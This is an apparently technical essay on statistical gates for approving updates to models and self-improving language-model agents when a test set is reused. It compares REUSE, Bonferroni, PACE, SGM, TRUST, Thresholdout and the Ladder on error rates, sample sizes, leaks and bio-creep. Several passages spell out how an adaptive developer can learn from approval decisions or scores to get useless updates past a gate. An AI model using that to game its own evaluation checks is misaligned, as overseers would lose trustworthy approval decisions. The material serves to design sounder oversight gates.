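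Brannath and colleagues propose a compromise in which a rejected hypothesis keeps part of its alpha. To test whether the effect exceeds a positive value $\mu$, their method holds back a fraction $q^{\mu}$ of the alpha and passes on the rest, with $q$ chosen by the statistician between 0 and 1. A small $q$ gives nearly the same rejections as the original graph, while a larger $q$ gives more informative bounds but fewer rejections. Kluge and Brannath (2026) find the same trade-off in trials with interim analyses and extend the compromise to them in *Informative simultaneous confidence intervals in graphical group sequential test procedures*.

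A simpler option for REUSE is to recycle only the half of alpha assigned to approval tests. False approvals and wrong bounds would then each account for at most half of alpha. In the example, the round 2 threshold after an approval would rise from 0.0007 to 0.0057, and the running total would remain valid.

Sun and colleagues also calculate a direct lower bound by comparing the current version with the original. This bound requires its own alpha, but it subtracts one margin of error for the whole series instead of one for each approval. In their experiment, it was higher than the running total in every run.

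### The Covertype experiment

That experiment used Covertype, a public dataset for predicting the type of forest cover from measurements such as elevation and soil type. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, acted as the developer. In each of 200 rounds, it proposed up to eight changes to a machine-learning pipeline, each altering at most two settings. Every version trained on the same 50,000 cases, and the language model received results on 20,000 development cases. The reused test set had either 2,000 or 10,000 cases. The researchers ran each gate 30 times at each test-set size and used 50,000 hidden cases to estimate the true gains.

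Five of the eight gates approved whichever candidate had the largest observed gain on the test set, with no statistical test. They differed in which earlier version the language model edited next, and two copied the search methods of SICA and DGM, existing self-improving agents. Another gate tested every candidate at the 5% level, a simplified form of *PACE* (2026), which limits the error rate of each decision but not of the whole run. The Bonferroni gate divided 5% equally among all 1,600 possible tests. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) similarly allocates risk over a whole run. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes a gate that aims to limit only the expected share of approvals that are false, but the experiment did not include a gate like it.

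In the table, the gain is the average improvement in accuracy over the original model, in percentage points. Approvals are averages per run, and false approvals are totals over 30 runs.

| Gate | Gain, 2,000 cases | Approvals | False | Gain, 10,000 cases | Approvals | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score, editing the current version | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 7.19 | 14.2 | 71 |
| Highest score, SICA-style | 6.36 | 12.3 | 72 | 6.56 | 12.5 | 62 |
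| Highest score, DGM-style | 3.89 | 6.4 | 34 | 4.03 | 7.2 | 18 |
| Highest score, editing one of the top four | 6.72 | 14.3 | 89 | 6.85 | 13.7 | 59 |
| Highest score, editing the best of a random group | 6.46 | 12.3 | 71 | 6.37 | 12.4 | 44 |
| 5% test for each candidate | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 7.23 | 8.1 | 3 |
| Bonferroni | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 6.90 | 6.5 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 7.19 | 5.9 | 0 |

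The gates without a statistical test made false approvals in most runs, but these did little lasting damage. The simplest of them matched REUSE's final accuracy at both sizes. Its worst approval lowered accuracy by 0.89 points, and later changes made up for such losses. A temporary loss is acceptable for an agent tuning a forest classifier, but a hospital would be using the worse model until the next good update arrived.

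The Bonferroni gate also made no false approvals, even though it corrected only for the number of tests and the language model could see test-set scores. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that this developer exploited the test set in a way that only correcting for the number of histories could prevent. Thirty runs are also too few to check the 5% limit closely, because zero false approvals in 30 runs is compatible with a true error rate as high as 9.5%.

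The lower bounds were correct in all 60 REUSE runs, but conservative. With 2,000 cases, the running total averaged 0.92 points and the direct bound averaged 3.10, while the true gain averaged 7.02. With 10,000 cases, the two bounds rose to 2.67 and 5.33.

### How much the development data contributed

With 2,000 test cases, REUSE gained three times as much accuracy as the Bonferroni gate, but the comparison was uneven because the two gates used the development data differently. The Bonferroni gate tested every candidate on the reused test set. With REUSE, the language model first improved a draft on the 20,000 development cases, and the draft went on to the test set only if its advantage on those cases was at least 1.645 standard errors. In ten further runs with 2,000 test cases, REUSE on average used the test set 4.3 times and approved 2.9 updates per run.

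This kept REUSE's thresholds above those of the Bonferroni gate. With half of each share used for the approval test, REUSE's first threshold was 0.00625, compared with 0.00003 for every test under the Bonferroni gate. Even after three approvals in a row, REUSE's fourth threshold was 0.00006.

Sun and colleagues also ran a version of REUSE that tested one candidate in every round, chosen by its accuracy on the development data. It approved 1.0 updates per run with 2,000 test cases and 3.3 with 10,000, compared with 1.3 and 6.5 for the Bonferroni gate. REUSE therefore approved fewer updates than the Bonferroni gate when its tests were not reserved for well-developed drafts, and most of its advantage at 2,000 cases probably came from that screening. The researchers did not try a Bonferroni gate with the same screening. If planned for ten tests, its threshold would have been 0.005, higher than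 REUSE's from the second test onwards, although it would not have accounted for adaptive choices.

The individual runs support the same reading. Four REUSE runs with 2,000 test cases gained between 9.7 and 10.8 points, while no run of any other gate gained more than 7.44. Without those four, REUSE's average would have been 6.54. Six of the seven other gates approved far more updates than REUSE without finding models this good, so the number of approvals probably doesn't explain the difference. Working through drafts may have let the language model combine several changes before a test.

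The choice of weights mattered less. Sun and colleagues tried eleven settings of the weights and of the split between the approval test and the lower bound, with ten runs per setting. REUSE made 317 approvals, none of them false, and the average gain stayed between 6.4 and 7.2 points.

To see whether the test on the reused set had any effect, the researchers weakened the screen. They cut the development set to 500 cases and passed any draft with a positive result on to a test set of 10,000. REUSE rejected all nine submitted updates that brought no true gain, and its 47 approvals were all correct. When the researchers approved every submission without a test, they made six false approvals across five of the ten runs. Final accuracy was similar with and without the test.

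In the main experiment, the development set was two to ten times as large as the reused test set, so the screen could identify good updates more precisely than the gate could. The weakened screen is more realistic for a hospital with 500 labelled test patients, which is unlikely to have another 20,000 for development.

### Why past approvals make the gate stricter

REUSE's thresholds fall quickly as approvals accumulate over a long run. Sun and colleagues prove that much of this decline is unavoidable by constructing a developer who learns from approvals alone. A small case with one candidate per round shows how the construction works.

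Suppose a gate corrects for 101 tests at an alpha of 5%, so an update passes if its observed gain is at least 3.3 standard errors. The developer gives each update a real gain of two standard errors and one new feature that makes no difference in the population. On the test set, the feature helps or hurts by chance. The update passes only if the feature adds at least 1.3 standard errors, which happens about one time in ten.

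After 100 rounds the gate has correctly approved about ten updates. But from each approval the developer has also learned that a useless feature happens to suit the test set. The final update has no real gain and only strengthens all ten of those features. Their chance advantages add up to ten times the average one, while the standard error of the sum grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$. The observed gain is about 5.5 standard errors, so the gate wrongly approves the update.

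With $K$ candidates in each of $t$ rounds and $p$ approvals, the developer can choose each lucky feature from about $Kt/p$ candidates. The luckiest of $N$ features has an advantage of roughly $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard errors, and combining $p$ of them multiplies this by $\sqrt p$. To refuse the final update, the gate needs a cut-off whose square is at least about

$$2p\,\ln(Kt/p).$$

In very long runs, REUSE's cut-off grows at nearly the same rate, so its count of histories is close to the best possible. A cut-off based only on the number of approvals, ignoring the refusals between them, would eventually fail.

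The proof covers gates whose cut-offs for the standardised gain depend only on the round and the number of earlier approvals. REUSE's exact sign test is not strictly in this class, and the developer constructed in the proof needs tasks with partial credit, so the result does not establish how strict every pass-or-fail gate must be. The explicit version of the bound also assumes at least about 3,000 candidates for each approval, whereas the Covertype runs had a few hundred. At smaller scales, REUSE can be stricter than this attack requires. In the example with ten approvals in 100 rounds, it would require a gain of about 9.4 standard errors, while the developer achieves 5.5.

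A fixed-sequence test keeps the full alpha after any number of approvals in a row, which is consistent with the result. With one candidate per round and no refusals, $t$ and $p$ are almost equal, so $\ln(t/p)$ is close to zero and the penalty disappears. The developer learns very little about the test set from an approval that was almost certain. The bound concerns histories with many refusals, and its explicit version assumes at least five rounds for every approval. If the gate picks the best of eight candidates each time, even an unbroken run of approvals carries a penalty, because each decision reveals which of the eight was best on the test set.

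On the unbroken path with one candidate, REUSE also counts only one history. Its threshold therefore falls from 0.0125 to 0.000125 over four rounds entirely because of the weights $w_t$ and $v_p$, and recycling can reverse most of that fall. Recycling can recover much less after many refusals, because the thresholds for all possible histories in each round must add up to at most alpha even with recycling, and ten approvals in 100 rounds can occur in about 17 trillion different orders.

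## How much the developer may learn about the test set

Decision-only feedback keeps the history tree small, but it tells the developer very little. Most developers would like to see at least a score. We can work out how much larger that would make the tree, because the developer hears one of a finite number of possible answers after each test.

### Counting possible answers

If each test has $r$ possible answers, there are $r^{t-1}$ histories before test $t$, and a series of $T$ tests has

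$$1+r+r^2+\dots+r^{T-1}=\frac{r^T-1}{r-1}$$

possible updates. The table applies this to ten tests, with an alpha of 10% split equally over the tree. The last column gives the number of patients needed for 80% power if an update truly raises AUC by 0.03 and the standard error is 0.02 on 500 patients, as before.

| Possible answers per test | Possible updates | Threshold | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
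| 2 | 1,023 | 1 in 10,000 | 4,600 |
| 10 | 1.1 billion | 9 in 100 billion | 11,600 |
| 100 | $10^{18}$ | 1 in $10^{19}$ | 21,600 |

Testing each of the ten updates on new patients would take about 22,300 patients in total, so with 100 possible answers, reusing the test set barely reduces the number of patients needed.

Exact scores require a larger correction because they can take so many values. With 50 events among 500 patients, the AUC can take 22,501 different values. The hospital can recruit more patients to offset the correction, but a larger test set has more possible scores, which increases the correction. If one patient in ten has the event, the test set becomes large enough to offset the correction at about 88,000 patients, four times as many as ten separate test sets would need. The p-values would also have to be accurate at thresholds below 1 in $10^{80}$, and no normal approximation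 is that accurate. An average squared error can take practically any value, so there is no useful count of its possible scores.

Cynthia Dwork and her co-authors express the same idea in bits in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. If everything the developer has heard fits into $k$ bits, there are at most $2^k$ possible histories, so the chance of an error is at most $2^k$ times the chance for a model fixed in advance. An approval or refusal is one bit, and a score out of 100 is about 6.6 bits.

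A gate can reveal fewer bits about the test set by reporting a score only after an approval. If two of the first nine updates passed and each approval came with one of 100 possible scores, there are $36\times100^2=360{,}000$ possible histories before the tenth test. If the gate had reported a score for every test, there would be $10^{18}$.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt used this idea in the Ladder, their rule for competition leaderboards. The organiser chooses a step $\eta$ and compares each submission's loss on the test set with the lowest loss reported so far. If the new loss is lower by more than $\eta$, the organiser reports it, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise the organiser repeats the lowest loss already reported. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so with a step of 0.01 the reported loss can improve only about 100 times, however many models the entrant submits.

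The guarantee concerns the best model so far. If $R_t$ is the score on the leaderboard after $t$ submissions to a test set of $n$ cases, then

$$P\Big(\big|\text{lowest true loss}-R_t\big|>\varepsilon+\eta\Big)\;\le\; e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n+(1/\eta+2)\ln(4t/\eta)+1}.$$

With the best choice of step, the error shrinks roughly with the cube root of $n$, so halving the error takes about eight times as many cases. The bound does not limit the family-wise error rate, because a model that is no better than the last one can still appear to improve by a step.

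Blum and Hardt also tried a version that replaces the fixed step with one standard error of the difference between the two models. Under the majority-vote attack on 4,000 labels, its scores stayed within the error expected from picking the best of many random lists. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle photo competition, it produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's leaderboard. In the final top ten, only the sixth and eighth places swapped.

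### Adding noise

The reusable holdout, which Dwork and her co-authors call Thresholdout, lets the developer study a training set freely and guards a separate test set, the holdout. For each model, the algorithm compares the training score with the test score:

1. If the two differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, the developer gets the training score back.
2. If they differ by more, the developer gets the test score with fresh noise added, and the algorithm deducts one unit from a budget.
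3. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

The noise provides differential privacy, which means replacing one patient in the test set would hardly change the probability of any answer, so the developer can learn little about these particular patients. With high probability, every answer is within a chosen margin of the truth until the budget runs out. The number of models can be exponential in the size of the test set, as long as few of them overfit the training data.

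In one experiment, the labels were random, so no model could be right more than half the time. The developer chose 500 of 10,000 meaningless variables, checking each one on both a training set and a test set of 10,000 cases. When the developer reused the test set in the ordinary way, the final model appeared over 63% accurate on it. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting, although its noise was weaker than the proof requires.

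The original method works only for averages over single cases. *Test Data Reuse for the Evaluation of Continuously Evolving Classification Algorithms* (Gossmann, Pezeshk and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to the AUC. The published code, DIDSR's *ThresholdoutAUC*, simulates five types of classifier, each retrained for 30 rounds and tested on one fixed dataset. The noisy answers substantially reduced overfitting and made the reported AUC slightly less certain. The formal guarantee is harder to use because, according to Rogers and colleagues, an earlier version of this work needed "unrealistically large" datasets. Gossmann later co-wrote the 2022 paper on graphical gates, which cites the size of the required test sets as a reason to report only decisions.

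### How many cases each method needs

The next table shows how many test cases are enough for each method to guarantee, with 95% probability, that every score is within ten percentage points of the model's true accuracy, even if the developer chooses each model after seeing the earlier answers. The figures come from worst-case bounds. For the Ladder, the guarantee covers only the best score so far, and the reusable holdout stops after its first correction.

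| What the developer sees | 15 models | 10,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | 700 | 350,000 |
| Accuracy rounded to a whole percentage point | 3,400 | 2.3 million |
| Exact accuracy, new test set for each model | 4,800 | 6.45 million |
| Exact accuracy, one test set | 6,300 | 7.9 million |
| Accuracy with Gaussian noise | 14,000 | 340,000 |
| The Ladder | 27,000 | 51,000 |
| The reusable holdout | 1.1 million | 2.1 million |

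For 15 models, the methods that add noise and the Ladder need more cases than a separate test set for each model. They save cases only in very long series, where the Ladder needs less than 1% as many as separate test sets. Rogers and colleagues likewise found that methods that add noise beat separate test sets only when both the dataset and the number of rounds were large.

These bounds protect against the worst possible developer, but most developers are far less dangerous, as the Kaggle results of Roelofs and colleagues suggest. Guess and Check, a method by Rogers and colleagues, takes advantage of this by correcting mainly for wrong guesses. In their tests it beat the simple alternatives with about 2,000 cases or more. In one run with 30,000 cases, only four of 40,000 guesses failed the check, and the guaranteed margin was almost always less than twice the actual error. The method suits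 a developer who wants estimates and has a few thousand labelled cases, but not a hospital with 500 cases.

Recent work suggests two approaches. One is to keep decision-only feedback and give the developer scores from separate development data, as REUSE does. The other is to measure how much information the developer uses to build the model, rather than how much feedback it receives. In the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, 32 tokens were usually enough to summarise a successful strategy. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about $10^{160}$ such summaries. A union bound over all of them needs about 18,600 cases for the margin in the table, however many scores the agent sees. The bound covers only a model rebuilt from the summary without the test set, so the gate would have to release that model instead of the original.

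### Leaks outside the gate

Even if the gate reports only decisions, the developer may learn about the test set in other ways. If someone can list, before the first test, every message a leak might carry, the leak can count as extra answers from the gate. Otherwise, the guarantee no longer holds for later updates that use the leaked information.

Suppose the gate refuses an update to the blood-pressure model, and an engineer opens the 40 test admissions with the worst predictions. Many of these patients were on dialysis, so the engineer adds kidney function to the next version. There are about $10^{59}$ ways to choose 40 admissions out of 500, and the records contain much more information, so no usable correction exists. The supplier could instead ask someone outside the team to read the records and report one of eight causes agreed in advance. Each test would have nine possible answers,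 and the number of possible updates over four tests would be 820 instead of 15.

The guarantee no longer holds if the training data include test patients, even if nobody has read a test result. The supplier might add records from a second hospital and not notice that 30 test patients had been transferred there. If the supplier finds the overlap before the test, it can retrain without those patients. It can also drop them from all later tests, because the other 470 remain independent of the update. The same problem occurs with language models when their training data include published benchmark answers.

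The developer can safely see how a released model performs on new patients, as with other consequences of an approval. But if the hospital's monitoring includes patients from the test set, perhaps because both cover the same wards in the same months, showing the developer individual errors would reveal test results and void the guarantee. If the hospital instead reports only one of ten grades after each test, the grade and the approval decision together allow 20 possible answers per test, and the correction has to cover 8,421 possible updates over four tests. Leaving test patients out of the monitoring avoids this correction.

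A second team may test its own model on the same 500 admissions. If the teams never discuss their results, each can keep its own tree, although the chance of at least one false approval is higher across both teams than for either alone. If they tell each other which updates passed, each team's next update may depend on both sets of decisions. The two series of 15 tests then become one series of 30, and the number of possible updates rises from 65,534 to about 1.1 billion. If one team sees scores and shares them, this count no longer applies, because it assumes the teams learn only which updates passed. Leaderboards have the same weakness when one entrant opens several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a bound for the Ladder in which the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

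Late approval of an older update also gives the developer extra information about the test set. Suppose the gate refuses update 1, then approves update 2 and recycles enough alpha to approve update 1. The developer now knows that the p-value of update 1 lies between its old threshold and its new one. If any approval can be followed by late approvals of any earlier refused updates, the number of different updates the developer might submit rises from 15 to 23 over four tests, and from 1,023 to 142,417 over ten. The supplier can count these possible updates if the edges and weights are fixed before testing begins, or avoid the increase by announcing late approvals only after the last test. If a manager looks at the old p-values and picks one to approve, the guarantee no longer holds.

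### Replacing the test set

The developer's knowledge of a test set becomes harmless once a new set replaces it. The new patients must come from the population the model is meant for, and their data must not have been used to build the updates. The tree then starts again from a single update, and the developer can give the old test set to its engineers.

To keep the chance of at least one false approval at 10% across successive test sets, the supplier has to divide alpha among the test sets as well as among the updates. If each of three test sets instead has its own alpha of 10%, that chance can reach 27%. The same requirement applies when a supplier replaces the test set because it dislikes a refusal.

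If the hospital replaces only 100 of its 500 test patients each quarter, the developer's updates may still depend on the other 400. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, 2026) warn that a sealed test set stops being independent once its results guide revisions, and that rotating cases does not by itself prevent this. They recommend basing release decisions either on cases that nobody used to select the update or on a protocol, fixed in advance, that limits feedback from repeated tests.

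*Data Split Strategies for Evolving Predictive Models* describes several ways to allocate new data. In the serial waterfall, new cases enter the test set while older ones move to validation and then to training. This makes good use of expensive labels, but a gate can restart its count only once every old case has left the test set.

The automatic testing system ease.ml/ci, by Renggli and colleagues, lets its users choose how feedback and replacement work together:

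- In the "full" mode, the developer sees every decision, and the system corrects for $2^T$ histories.
- In the "none" mode, the decisions go to someone outside the development team, so a correction for $T$ tests is enough.
- In the "firstChange" mode, the developer sees the decisions but needs a new test set after the first approval.

With only refusals to respond to, a developer in "firstChange" mode has $T$ possible updates for each test set instead of $2^T-1$.

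If the hospital replaces the test set after each approval, the number of patients it needs depends on how many updates pass. In the earlier example, each test set needs about 2,200 patients for up to ten tests at an alpha of 10%, while a single test set used for the full tree needs 4,600. After one approval, the hospital has used two test sets and about 4,500 patients. After three approvals, it has used four test sets and 8,900 patients, even if it gives each set its own alpha. Replacement therefore suits a gate that rarely approves updates, or a hospital that can easily get new labels from its bedside monitors.

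### Developing without reasons for refusal

A developer who is told only that an update was refused does not know what to fix. The blood-pressure gate might have refused it because its AUC gain was too small, or because its average predicted risk was too high, which may need only a simple adjustment to the predictions. The update may also be good, but 500 patients may be too few to show it. A developer who cannot tell these cases apart may abandon a good update or spend alpha on retesting a bad one with only slight changes.

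The gate could reveal which of its three tests the update failed first. The developer would then get one of four answers each time, including a pass, and could use the answers so far to choose the next update. Over 15 rounds, this allows about 358 million possible updates. In the example with equal thresholds, the hospital would need 11,000 patients instead of 6,400. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that developers often want p-values and confidence intervals too, and suggest combining graphical gates with differential privacy as future work.

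Developers can use separate development data to look for explanations without learning more about the test set. The engineer who wanted to read the worst 40 admissions can read 40 from the development set instead, find the dialysis patients there and try several remedies. If an update does well on the development data but fails the gate, the cause is more likely to be a small test set than a bad idea.

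Heavy use of the development data will make some updates look better than they are. That wastes tests, but it does not raise the chance of a false approval above alpha, because the gate does not use the development scores. The main drawback of setting aside development data is that fewer labels remain for the gate. If a hospital keeps half of its 1,000 labelled admissions for development, the gate has only 500, and the standard error of every AUC gain is about 40% larger than with all 1,000. The developer also cannot use development data to explain a refusal caused by patients missing from it, such as those from a hospital represented only in the test set.

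## Which errors the gate should count

The family-wise error rate counts a series with ten false approvals the same as a series with one. It also counts approving a useless update the same as approving a dangerous one, because the null hypothesis "no better than the original model" is true of both. Under a strict limit on this rate, the developer has more updates refused, needs more test patients or gets less feedback. Whether the limit is worth these drawbacks depends on how much harm a false approval does.

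### What a false approval costs

Suppose half of a developer's updates are useless and the other half truly raise AUC by 0.03, with the usual standard error of 0.02. Raising the threshold from 1% to 10% increases the chance of approving a good update from 20% to 59%, and the chance of approving a useless one from 1% to 10%. The looser gate approves about four extra good updates for each extra useless one, so it is the better choice unless a false approval does more than four times as much harm as a good update does good.

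A company whose agent sorts forest maps can restore the old version in minutes, so it should probably accept that trade. A hospital can also restore its old blood-pressure model, but doing so doesn't undo the harm to a patient whose alarm never sounded. Even where no patients are involved, rollback doesn't recover the resources a developer has spent building on a bad version, or the improvements the developer might have found on a different path, as Wu and colleagues point out.

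Robertson and colleagues note that the family-wise error rate is more common in clinical trials, which test few hypotheses and must satisfy regulators. For long series they prefer the false discovery rate, the expected share of approvals that are false. With $V$ false approvals among $R$ approvals, it is

$$\text{FDR}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right].$$

The false discovery rate is the expected share of approved updates that are useless. If every update is useless, any approval makes this share 100%, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. The two differ when some updates are good. One false approval among twenty approvals counts as a full error for the family-wise rate but only as 5% for the false discovery rate.

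A false discovery rate of 10% can mean that a tenth of the approvals are false in every series, or that all of them are false in one series out of ten. A stricter alternative is to control the false discovery exceedance, which is the probability that the share of false approvals ever reaches a chosen limit. Robertson and colleagues recommend it when there are few hypotheses or the tests are strongly correlated, and both conditions often hold when a test set is reused.

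### Limits per candidate and per run

*PACE* limits the chance of wrongly approving a candidate, separately for each candidate. The candidate and the version in use attempt the same tasks, and an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money. On each task that only one version solves, the gambler bets half the money on the candidate, so a win multiplies the total by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. If the candidate is no better, the bets are at best fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The gate approves the candidate as soon as the money reaches 20 units, which takes eight wins if there are no losses.

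If a gate limits the chance of false approval to 5% for each candidate, it can still approve up to 1.5 of 30 useless candidates on average. The proof in *PACE* also covers only a candidate that does not depend on the test tasks. *PACE* examines the effect of reusing those tasks only through experiments, in which small language models rewrote their own prompts and each change was accepted or rejected based on results from a set of 40 questions.

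When no real gain was available, a greedy gate, which approves any update that scores higher, made 13 to 21 approvals per run. Between 72% and 100% of them were false, and the weakest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. PACE made fewer than one approval per run. In another experiment, where a real gain of about 18 points was available, PACE achieved 14 points of it and the greedy gate achieved all 18, but 17% of the greedy gate's approvals were false. *PACE* advises against its own default settings when real gains are likely to be tiny and missing one is worse than a false approval.

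The Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) of Wu and colleagues limits the chance of any false approval over the whole run. One of its schedules gives the $k$-th test the level $\alpha/[k(k+1)]$, and these levels add up to at most $\alpha$. The proof requires each test to be valid given everything the developer already knows, which normally requires new data for each test.

In a demonstration on images, Wu and colleagues instead drew 25,000 cases for each test, at random and with replacement, from a fixed pool of 49,968. New draws keep the test valid even if the developer has seen earlier results, but only for accuracy on that pool. If a useless feature happens to improve accuracy on the pool, further draws from it will not reveal that the feature is useless.

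In their simulations of 40 rounds, SGM's stricter limit reduced the share of runs with a false approval to 0.15–0.20%, from 3.35–3.95% when each candidate was tested at 5%. SGM also ended with worse performance and needed more test data in all four settings. In one setting, it approved 5.0 good updates per run instead of 5.4 and used 20% more comparisons. At least 98.7% of the reduction in errors came from runs whose only false approvals had no effect, so the stricter limit prevented very little harm.

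A different simulation compared SGM with a gate that approved any candidate ahead on eight sampled tasks. That gate made a false approval in 76.5% of runs, and every one of those runs included a harmful update. SGM made no false approvals in 2,000 runs, but needed about nine times as many comparisons. A gate that tested each candidate at the 5% level also made no false approvals, with slightly fewer comparisons than SGM.

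### TRUST's error budget

Gao and colleagues adapt the false discovery rate to self-improving agents in a gate called TRUST. Their false evolution rate is the expected share of approved updates that lower the true score by at least a tolerance $\varepsilon$. In their main experiment, $\varepsilon$ is 10 percentage points and the limit on the rate, $q$, is 30%.

TRUST starts with a budget $B_1=q$. If the gate has approved $R_{t-1}$ updates before round $t$, the level for the next test and the remaining budget are

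$$\alpha_t=\rho_t B_t\,(R_{t-1}+1),\qquad B_{t+1}=B_t-\frac{\alpha_t}{R_{t-1}+1},$$

subject to a cap on $\alpha_t$. The fraction $\rho_t$ is normally one divided by the number of rounds left, so a run of 30 rounds spends 0.01 of the budget in each. The first test then has a level of 1%. After four approvals the level is 5%, and after nine it is 10%.

This works because the more updates have already been approved, the less a later false approval can add to the final share of false approvals. A false approval in round $t$ adds at most $1/(R_{t-1}+1)$ to that share and has probability at most $\alpha_t$, so its expected contribution is no more than the amount deducted from the budget. The deductions never total more than $q$. A graphical procedure recycles an approved update's alpha only once, whereas each approval under TRUST raises the level of every later test.

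The next table compares the levels for three tests in a run of 30. The SGM row uses the schedule above.

| Gate | Test 1, no approvals | Test 10, four approvals | Test 20, nine approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE, 5% per candidate | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| SGM, 5% per run | 0.025 | 0.00045 | 0.00012 |
| TRUST, $q$ = 5% | 0.0017 | 0.0083 | 0.017 |
| TRUST, $q$ = 30% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Before each test, a language model reads the proposed change and the earlier results, and can raise or lower how much of its budget TRUST spends. Bad advice can waste budget but cannot push TRUST over the limit, because the gate deducts whatever it spends. In one comparison, the final score was 44.9% with the advice and 43.8% without it, a difference smaller than the standard error of either score.

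### E-values and the assumed bias

TRUST measures evidence with an e-value, a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The gambler's money in PACE is an example. An e-value $E$ satisfies

$$P(E\ge 1/\alpha)\le\alpha,$$

so a test at 1% requires an e-value of 100, and one at 5% requires 20. Many online methods for the false discovery rate use p-values and need independent tests. With e-values, the tests may depend on one another, provided each e-value is valid given the history before it.

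On a reused test set, that condition is the difficulty. TRUST converts each difference in score, $D$, to $Y=(1+D)/2$, so an update that loses exactly 10 points has an average $Y$ of 0.45. After each task, it multiplies the e-value by

$$1+\eta\,\frac{Y-u}{u},$$

where $\eta$ is the fraction of the money at stake and $u$ is the value to beat. For tasks the gate has never used, $u$ is 0.45. For reused tasks, TRUST raises it by up to $\beta=0.01$, which corresponds to two percentage points of score. An update with a true loss of 10 points may therefore look like one that loses 8, but no better.

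Gao and colleagues assume this limit on the bias rather than deriving it from the number of rounds or the feedback the agent receives, and they leave open how to estimate $\beta$ from data. In the majority-vote attack described earlier, a developer who saw full scores produced a bias of about ten points on 500 cases. The history tree needs no allowance for bias, but it requires feedback to be limited to the gate's decisions, whereas an agent under TRUST may learn about individual failures.

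### What TRUST achieved

Gao and colleagues tested the gates on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, with two language models. Each of the six combinations of benchmark and model had five runs of 30 rounds, with 200 validation cases for the gate and 300 separate cases to measure the true effect. The table shows averages over the six combinations. An inferior update here is one with no gain on the separate cases.

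| Gate | Final gain, points | Inferior share of approvals | Share of good updates approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.64 | 45.59% | 50.6% |
| PACE | 22.40 | 1.11% | 8.4% |
| SGM, Hoeffding's bound | 2.77 | 0% | 0.6% |
| SGM, Bernstein's bound | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.84 | 2.78% | 14.3% |

TRUST gained slightly more than the greedy gate and made far fewer bad approvals. The largest fall from an earlier peak averaged 0.05 points under TRUST and 4.96 under the greedy gate. PACE had an even lower share of inferior approvals, but approved fewer good updates and gained less in all six combinations.

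The measured 2.78% is far below the average of 30% of approvals that TRUST's guarantee allows to lose 10 points or more. The result depends on the correction for reuse. In one of the six combinations, the inferior share was 23% with $\beta=0$, 10% with $\beta=0.01$ and 0% with $\beta=0.03$.

The two SGM gates approved only three updates between them, but this does not show that a family-wise limit must be so strict. With 200 cases and a level of 1%, Hoeffding's bound requires an observed gain of more than 21 points. If the cases are pass-or-fail and two versions differ on 20 of them, an exact sign test at the same level requires 16 wins, a gain of 6 points. REUSE, which uses that test and also limits the family-wise error rate, approved several updates per run in the Covertype experiment.

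### How small losses add up

TRUST's tolerance lets an update lose nine points without counting as an error. Trial statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, because it checks only that a new treatment isn't worse than the old one by a set margin or more. A hospital might use one to accept a slightly less accurate model that needs fewer blood tests.

Such a test allows bio-creep when each approved version becomes the comparator for the next. With a margin of 0.01 AUC, the null hypothesis for update $j$ is

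$$H_j:\quad \text{AUC}(f_j)\le\text{AUC}(f_{a(j)})-0.01.$$

If the gate correctly approves ten updates in a row, all that follows is

$$\text{AUC}(f_{10})>\text{AUC}(f_0)-10\times0.01.$$

A model that starts at 0.80 could end just above 0.70 without any false approvals, so no limit on false approvals would prevent this decline.

A larger test set can make the decline faster. Suppose each update truly loses 0.005, and the gate passes an update only if a test at the 5% level rules out a loss of more than 0.01. With 500 patients, the test rarely rules out such a loss, so only about 8% of updates pass. With 50,000 patients, about 80% pass.

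Comparing every update with the original model keeps the total loss below 0.01 but allows later gains to be lost. Adding a comparison with the last approved version, as the FDA asks in change control plans, only slows that loss. A model that has risen from 0.80 to 0.85 can still fall almost to 0.79 in small steps. To prevent that, the gate must compare each update with the best version so far, or with every version it has approved.

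Feng and colleagues compared several such policies in their 2019 study of bio-creep. They called an approval bad if the new model was unacceptable relative to any previously approved one. The Reset policy tests each update against the last approved model at the 5% level, and the Baseline policy tests each update against the original model at the same level. The BAC policy (for "bad approval count") tests each update against all approved models and limits the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 consecutive periods to 0.2. This table gives the results for the developer who alternated small losses in sensitivity and specificity over 200 periods.

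| Policy | Approved models, including the original | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 1.0 | 0.788 | 0.787 |
| Reset | 9.9 | 0.715 | 0.719 |
| Baseline | 2.2 | 0.779 | 0.778 |
| BAC | 2.0 | 0.778 | 0.781 |

Reset lost about seven points on each measure. In the simulation where proposals repeatedly improved and declined, Baseline did worst, with up to 6.3 bad approvals in a window. BAC made no bad approvals in either simulation. When every proposal was a large improvement, BAC reached the same final performance as Reset but more slowly, with an average sensitivity over the period of 0.753, compared with 0.771 for Reset.

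If BAC's window were unlimited, the policy would never recover the alpha it spends and would eventually approve almost nothing. The 15-period window avoids this, but its limit allows nearly three bad approvals over 200 periods. The policy tests on newly collected patient data, so its guarantee does not extend to a reused test set.

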